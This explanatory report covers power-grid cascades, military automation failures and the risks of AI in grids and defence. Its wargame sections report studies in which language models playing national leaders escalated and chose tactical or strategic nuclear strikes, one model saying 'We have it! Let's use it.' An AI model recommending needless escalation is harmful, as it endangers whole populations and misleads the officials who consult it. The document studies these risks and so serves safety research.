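A power grid can't stop for five minutes while people work out what went wrong, as a stock exchange can, because it stores very little electricity and generators have to match demand every second. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal level (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe). If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Large changes in either direction can damage turbines, so power stations disconnect to protect them.

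### Why faults spread

When a power line disconnects, its load can shift to the lines around it, which heat up, expand and sag towards the trees below. Devices called relays measure the current and voltage on each line and, when they detect a fault, disconnect or "trip" the line, often in less than a tenth of a second. This saves the line from damage but adds load to the lines around it.

On 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a major line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly and other lines became overloaded, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators.

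Faults can also spread through voltage. Operators control voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth in the wires without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power and lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power.

The main defence is the N−1 rule, which requires operators to run the grid so that it can lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. After such a loss, they have to prepare the grid to survive the next one, and the North American rules of 2003 gave them 30 minutes to do so. In the branching model, this rule keeps λ low, but it works only if operators know which lines and generators they have lost.

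### The alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and parts of the US had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). AI played no part in the blackout, which the report traces to overgrown trees, poor planning and the failure of ordinary alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy. Without working alarms, operators in northern Ohio didn't know that their part of the grid was failing.

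| Time (p.m.) | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | Lines working | Alarm program stalls unnoticed |
| 2:54 | Lines working | Backup server fails as well |
| 3:05 | First major line hits a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 3:32 | Second major line hits a tree and trips | No alarm |
| 3:41 | Third major line hits a tree and trips | An operator reports computer trouble a minute later |
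| 4:05 | A fourth major line trips on overload | Too late to stop the cascade |
| 4:13 | More than 508 generating units are offline | |

The alarm program got stuck on one alarm, and new ones piled up behind it. When the main server failed at 2:41, the system moved its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted technicians, who restarted the main server but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked. The manufacturer, GE, later found a race condition, the same kind of fault that emptied Amazon's address record in 2025.

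FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting accurate data, and the operators could have checked it by hand. They had no reason to, because a screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has failed. The system had no alarm for that failure, and the control room had no wall map of the network. A neighbouring utility phoned at 2:32 and again at 3:19 about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it, so they saw no problem.

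The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but its program for estimating the state of the grid lacked information about one failed line in another part of Ohio and gave no useful results until 3:41.

All three lines that hit trees were carrying less than their emergency limits, the first only 44% of its limit. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail too. A relay then tripped the fourth major line, which was carrying over 120% of its rating, because the heavy current and low voltage resembled a distant short circuit. The cascade then blacked out much of the region in about seven minutes.

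The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW of demand in the area the blackout eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators didn't try to do it manually.

Better software could have helped a great deal in that hour, for instance by comparing the silent alarms with the data still arriving. But an AI assistant that condenses alarms for operators would take on the alarm program's role and its dangers. If it wrote a fluent summary from data an hour old, the operators would have even less reason to check for themselves.

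### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Spain, the problem was high voltage rather than overloaded lines, and operators had seconds to respond instead of an hour. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report by a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows in the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

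At 12:32 p.m. the voltage began to climb. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW, they therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further. Plants then began to disconnect to protect themselves, and each one that left stopped absorbing reactive power altogether. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the timing of most of what followed:

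| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

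The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first of these disconnections. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest, started as designed. But load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers leaves the lines carrying even less power, which can raise the voltage further.

Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have brought the voltage down, but operators had to connect them by hand. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in use.

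Spain also had almost no margin for high voltage. It allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, while most of Europe stops at 420, and some plants had to stay connected only up to 435. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects commentators' claims that the blackout was caused by renewable energy or by a lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed. It quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia wouldn't have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid. Solar and wind plants can control voltage, but Spain hadn't required them to. The grid operator had noticed this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

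EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more emphasis on how operators ran the grid. It notes that they made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and that fewer power stations able to control voltage were scheduled than on any other day of 2025. EPRI is a research institute, but Iberdrola and Endesa, which own Spanish power stations, paid for the review. The panel found that some conventional power stations also did less to control voltage than they should have. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, so both accounts can be right.

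The panel wants shunt reactors to switch automatically, which requires only a fixed rule, not AI. An AI adviser that needed a person's approval would have been too slow to help in the last 27 seconds. It might have helped earlier in the morning by warning that calming the swings would use up the remaining voltage margin.

### What AI does on the grid today

Most AI in grid operation produces forecasts and advice. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, uses machine learning for forecasts and for recommendations to operators during critical moments (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and poor records limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system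 had read, what it had done and why.

AI agents have started to do planning work. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses them to prepare studies of whether new power stations can safely connect to its grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents cut about two weeks of manual data preparation to hours. Established simulation software still calculates the power flows, and engineers make the final decisions. This division of labour is sensible because an agent's mistake in preparing the data has to get past both the software and an engineer.

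Planning may also be where AI can do most to prevent cascades. In Power Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says operators analyse only a handful of possibly billions of scenarios. His team trains models on grid data and reports speedups of up to a thousandfold. The gain is largest for rare combinations of failures, but models have the least data on these, so engineers would still need to check the worst cases with slower physical simulations.

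No operator is publicly known to let a language model or other learning system switch high-voltage lines without a person's approval. Relays and automatic load shedding act without approval, but they follow rules that engineers wrote and can read. AI has more freedom at the edges of the grid, where it can adjust the heating and cooling of large buildings. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a simulation of a very cold week in Europe in which this kind of control more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. An error in a building's controls might leave an office cold, which is much less serious than a blackout.

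### Testing AI as a grid operator

RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators, giving AI to more and more of the operators. The grid as a whole began to perform worse. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret their moves and respond. Each operator may have made better decisions on its own terms, but the grid depended on operators being able to predict one another.

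RTE, the French grid operator, has held contests in which learning agents run a simulated grid in Grid2Op. An agent can reroute power or change how much each generator produces, and it fails if the grid blacks out. In the 2020 contest, a simulated opponent also cut power lines without warning. The organisers judged one rescue by the best agent superhuman, but even the winners let the grid black out in some of the tests. Newer agents are surely better, but the standard for a real grid is very high.

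A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If 99.99% of them are sound, it still makes about ten bad ones a year. The N−1 rule requires the grid to keep working after losing any single line, so on an ordinary day it can survive one bad decision. The danger is that errors will cluster on unusual days, when conditions least resemble the training data and the grid has already lost its safety margin.

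Language models can also make up facts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon on systems that combine these models with knowledge of grid physics, and plans to test them in its own control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The systems are meant to support human operators during storms and attacks. A test centre is the right place to start, but failure rates measured there will mean little unless the scenarios include broken sensors and stale data like FirstEnergy's.

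### Data centres that leave together

AI can destabilise a grid without controlling any of it. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, caused six brief voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. Many data centres have protective equipment that counts dips and switches to backup power after three within a minute. About 60 data centres switched almost simultaneously, removing 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

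That is as much demand as FirstEnergy needed to shed in 2003, but here nobody had requested the drop. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid coped easily. However, operators plan mainly for the sudden loss of a power station, whereas losing customers raises the voltage, which was also the problem in Spain.

Each data centre's equipment worked as its owner intended, but the settings were so similar that 60 data centres disconnected together. By March 2026, large customers had asked to connect about 410,000 MW to the ERCOT grid, T&D World reports. Many of those projects will never be built, but if a tenth of the requested capacity were built and a tenth of that disconnected at once, Texas would suddenly lose 4,100 MW of demand. Requiring data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips would remove much of this risk.

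### Reserves, islands and manual control

Grids keep spare generation ready for a sudden loss. Continental Europe plans for losing 3,000 MW at once, and Spain had lost less than that, roughly 2,500 MW, by 12:33:18. This is another sign that a shortage of power wasn't the main problem.

AI forecasts could let operators hold smaller reserves, but shared errors would make that dangerous. Suppose five neighbouring grids each have a typical forecast error of 200 MW. If the errors are independent, the typical error for all five together is about 450 MW, because some cancel out. If all five use the same model and it misjudges a cold front, the combined error is 1,000 MW, because the errors add up.

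When reserves aren't enough, operators shed load, or the grid splits into islands, each of which has to balance its own supply and demand. In 2003, most of New England kept power as part of such an island, helped by fast automatic load shedding. In 2025, the split from France protected the rest of Europe, but the Spanish and Portuguese grids were already collapsing.

The last resort is for people to restart the grid by hand. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and neighbouring areas had to supply those regions. Some power stations and local network companies lost their phone links. The panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years and communications that keep working for at least 24 hours in a blackout.

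Operators also need to practice handling emergencies. FirstEnergy's operators had never trained for a major emergency on a simulator, and EPRI notes that Europe still has no common requirement for such training.

### The rules on AI in critical infrastructure

North America's grid standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. Congress responded with a 2005 law that made them enforceable, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. Control rooms now need certified human operators and a monitor that warns them if the alarm software fails. Both rules would apply to a control room that relied heavily on AI. The cybersecurity standards fit AI less well because their writers didn't have self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind, according to *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from the training company HSI.

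The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The system's makers must manage risks, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it. The logs would partly solve the problem that Wilden's expert described. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

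The category may also be narrower than it seems. The Act's introduction describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI that detects fires in a substation fits that description, but one that decides which power stations run might not, even though its errors could do far more harm.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other governments published joint principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to make sure the equipment can fall back to a safe state without the AI, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The principles are voluntary, as the grid standards were in 2003.

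## Defence systems

Unlike the storms and worn-out equipment that threaten a power grid, an opponent in a war looks for weaknesses and reacts to every move. If software misjudges a certain kind of target, the enemy can imitate that kind of target. Soldiers may have a minute to decide whether an object on a radar screen is a missile, and they can't undo a strike on the wrong aircraft. They also can't wait safely, as air traffic controllers could by keeping planes at their gates, because the object may be a missile.

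Armed forces automated much of their defence work long before modern AI. Crews acted on the machine's error in some cases, and officers stopped it in others.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its software uses radar data to classify objects in the sky as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. It also checks for friendly planes by exchanging coded signals with them, which is known as identification friend or foe (IFF), according to MIT Technology Review. The software was ordinary automation, not modern AI, and could fire on an operator's command or by itself.

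On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, according to a UK Ministry of Defence report summarised by FlightGlobal. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the crew. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the soldiers couldn't compare their screen with a wider picture of the air traffic. They believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

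The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British report blamed the procedures, the training and the criteria for classifying targets. The two findings are compatible, because a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the rules depend on the classification being right.

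On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. The military analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had targeted the plane.

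Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The two friendly jets they also shot down make up 18% of the eleven shootdowns, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

One reason for the high rate is that almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the first month. If Patriot software had examined all of them and mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, along with nine for real missiles. A classifier can therefore be 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft and still be wrong in nearly a third of its alarms.

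The Army had trained crews to trust the software because people react too slowly to a volley of ballistic missiles, so automation bias was partly a result of policy. The US defence think tank CNAS (2017) describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, wrote that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

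### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another nuclear power, so every warning of such an attack has been false. In the three best-known cases, people stopped the error. These warning systems were also ordinary automation.

| Date | Fault | Time available | Check that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, US | A simulated attack, meant for training, entered the live warning system | Under 30 minutes, of which the check took about six | Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing |
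| 3 and 6 June 1980, US | A failed computer chip put false numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles | Perhaps 10 minutes for missiles launched from submarines | The sensors showed nothing, and displays at different command posts disagreed |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches | Under 30 minutes | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction |

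In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five US missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real American attack would almost certainly be much larger, since a small one would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, it is doubtful that anyone can know whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion, because official doctrine favoured immediate retaliation.

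Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in 1979, when the screens showed a large attack of the kind planners expected. The US officers needed a second source of information and had one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither a working IFF signal nor a link to other units. Access to a second source probably mattered more than the character of the people involved, though the Patriot crew also had much less time.

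An AI system could improve on both records by recognising patterns faster and giving leaders longer to think, as Chatham House points out. It could also remove the second source, because if one model combines every sensor's readings into a single assessment, the officer who phones a radar station may be given that same assessment. Keeping the raw readings available, along with staff who can interpret them, would preserve the check that worked in 1979 and 1980.

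False warnings led US fighters to take off in 1979 and bomber crews to start their engines in 1980. During a crisis, the Soviet Union could have mistaken these precautions for preparations to attack.

### AI in targeting and command

Militaries already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. The best-known targeting system is the US military's Maven, which searches drone images and other data for possible targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic quarrelled publicly, partly over the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

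Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It doesn't have to use AI, and many drones aren't autonomous because a person chooses each target. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International says there are growing reports that militaries are already testing and deploying such weapons. But public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

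No military appears to have published an error rate for AI targeting in combat. The best-known figures come from journalists and are now old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Newer versions of Maven are probably much better.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported claims by Israeli intelligence officers that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

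If the allegation is right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and reviewers had little chance of finding them in 20 seconds. In the magazine's account, a person approved each strike, so a rule requiring human approval would not by itself have prevented this.

### Language models as national leaders

Commanders may also ask language models what to do in a crisis. Researchers have tested this with wargames, simulations in which players make the decisions of governments or armies.

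The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three situations, ten times each. In each run, one model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, and each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

All five language models escalated at the start of the 14-day simulation, and none de-escalated significantly, even when no conflict had begun. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear strikes in about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) later repeated the simulation with two changes that need no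 technical skill, and escalation fell substantially.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the main comparison of AI models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a wargame about a fictional clash between US and Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

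The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two GPT-4 models were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how particular leaders will behave. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, reported a similar problem with AI players imitating Russia, which acted too rationally and could underplay the psychology of Russia's leaders.

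### The 2026 nuclear simulations

In the most discussed recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

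At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, and three games ended in full strategic war. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of them. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a safety test without a deadline would have made the model look more restrained than it is.

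Critics have found problems with the 95% figure. The rules gave territory to whichever side chose the more forceful action, so a model trying to win had a reason to escalate. The game also included random accidents, which could only make an action more severe. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, reports that these accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars and that nuclear strikes made up at most 11% of any model's actions.

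The 11% and 95% figures can both be right. A game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 choices. If each choice had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 97% of games would include at least one. How alarming the rate sounds depends largely on whether one counts choices or games.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample but asked only single questions. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

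A rate below 2% is far lower than Payne's results suggest, but a crisis involves many decisions. A 2% chance on each of 32 independent choices gives a 48% chance of at least one nuclear strike. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, and one restrained choice may make the next more restrained, so this calculation shows only that a low rate per question can still mean a high overall risk.

All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, 78% of nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so asking again would often have exposed the disagreement. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, so repeating the question would have helped less. The rate of nuclear threats or use also varied with the country the model was advising, from 10% for the United States to 31%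 for North Korea. Language may matter too, since some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

### Do the models or the games cause the escalation?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about how people would fight. They suspect that the training texts influence how the models play. Classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting a defeat to avoid a nuclear war.

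League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offer another explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players, two nuclear powers with a border dispute, avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers can't yet separate these causes.

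This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a government that consults an AI adviser in a crisis will probably tell the adviser its goals, and these players escalated when they were given goals.

More realistic scenarios may produce calmer results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited, and stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes. The largest gap in the evidence is still the lack of a human comparison. Nobody has published results from people playing Payne's game, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers either. People might escalate too under rules that reward it, so the simulations can't establish whether current models are more dangerous than human leaders.

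### The flash war argument

A cautious model could still be part of a dangerous system if it faces another machine. Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides escalate a conflict before people can intervene. They draw an analogy with the flash crash of 2010.

A military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so both sides have a reason to automate their responses. Neither can test its system against the other's, because armies keep such software secret. A false alarm or a misread manoeuvre could then trigger a response that the other side's system treats as an attack. The two systems are tightly coupled, but the militaries running them don't cooperate, and no outside authority can pause both the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

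The branching model's propagation factor gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose automated systems answer each strike with 1.2 strikes on average, and each round of replies takes five seconds. If people need two minutes to intervene, the exchange will have reached its 24th round, with about 80 strikes in that round alone. If the systems answer with only 0.9 strikes on average, the exchange will almost certainly have died out by then. Missiles take longer to arrive and armies run out of them, so this example fits cyberattacks or swarms of small drones at close range better than nuclear war.

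The usual reply is that militaries have strong reasons to keep control. Commanders use force for a purpose, and a weapon that starts an unwanted war defeats that purpose. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive a first strike can wait and check before responding. Armies can also limit automatic responses to defence, such as shooting down incoming missiles, which need not provoke retaliation. Ships and air-defence batteries have had automatic modes for decades without starting a war.

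This reply is persuasive for nuclear weapons but weaker for conventional fighting. The Patriot crews wanted control too, but their training and the time available made it harder to exercise. Trading firms also had strong reasons to control their programs in 2010 and 2012, and failed to. States may also gain from giving up some control. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less power to call them off. A flash war between major powers seems unlikely in any one crisis, but keeping the average automatic response below one strike per strike received would make it much less likely. Generals can set such a limit in advance.

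### Rules on autonomous weapons

Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Countries have not agreed on rules specific to these weapons.

On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop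 international 'killer robots' pact*).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a UN committee the month before. The convention works by consensus, which lets a few countries block what most want. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

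Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises cover the decision itself but not the warnings and advice that inform it, where the faults of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing to reduce the chance of unintended attacks, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In 2003, people chose the Patriot's operating mode, wrote its rules of engagement and sat at its controls, so both shootdowns could arguably have met the directive's standard for human judgement.
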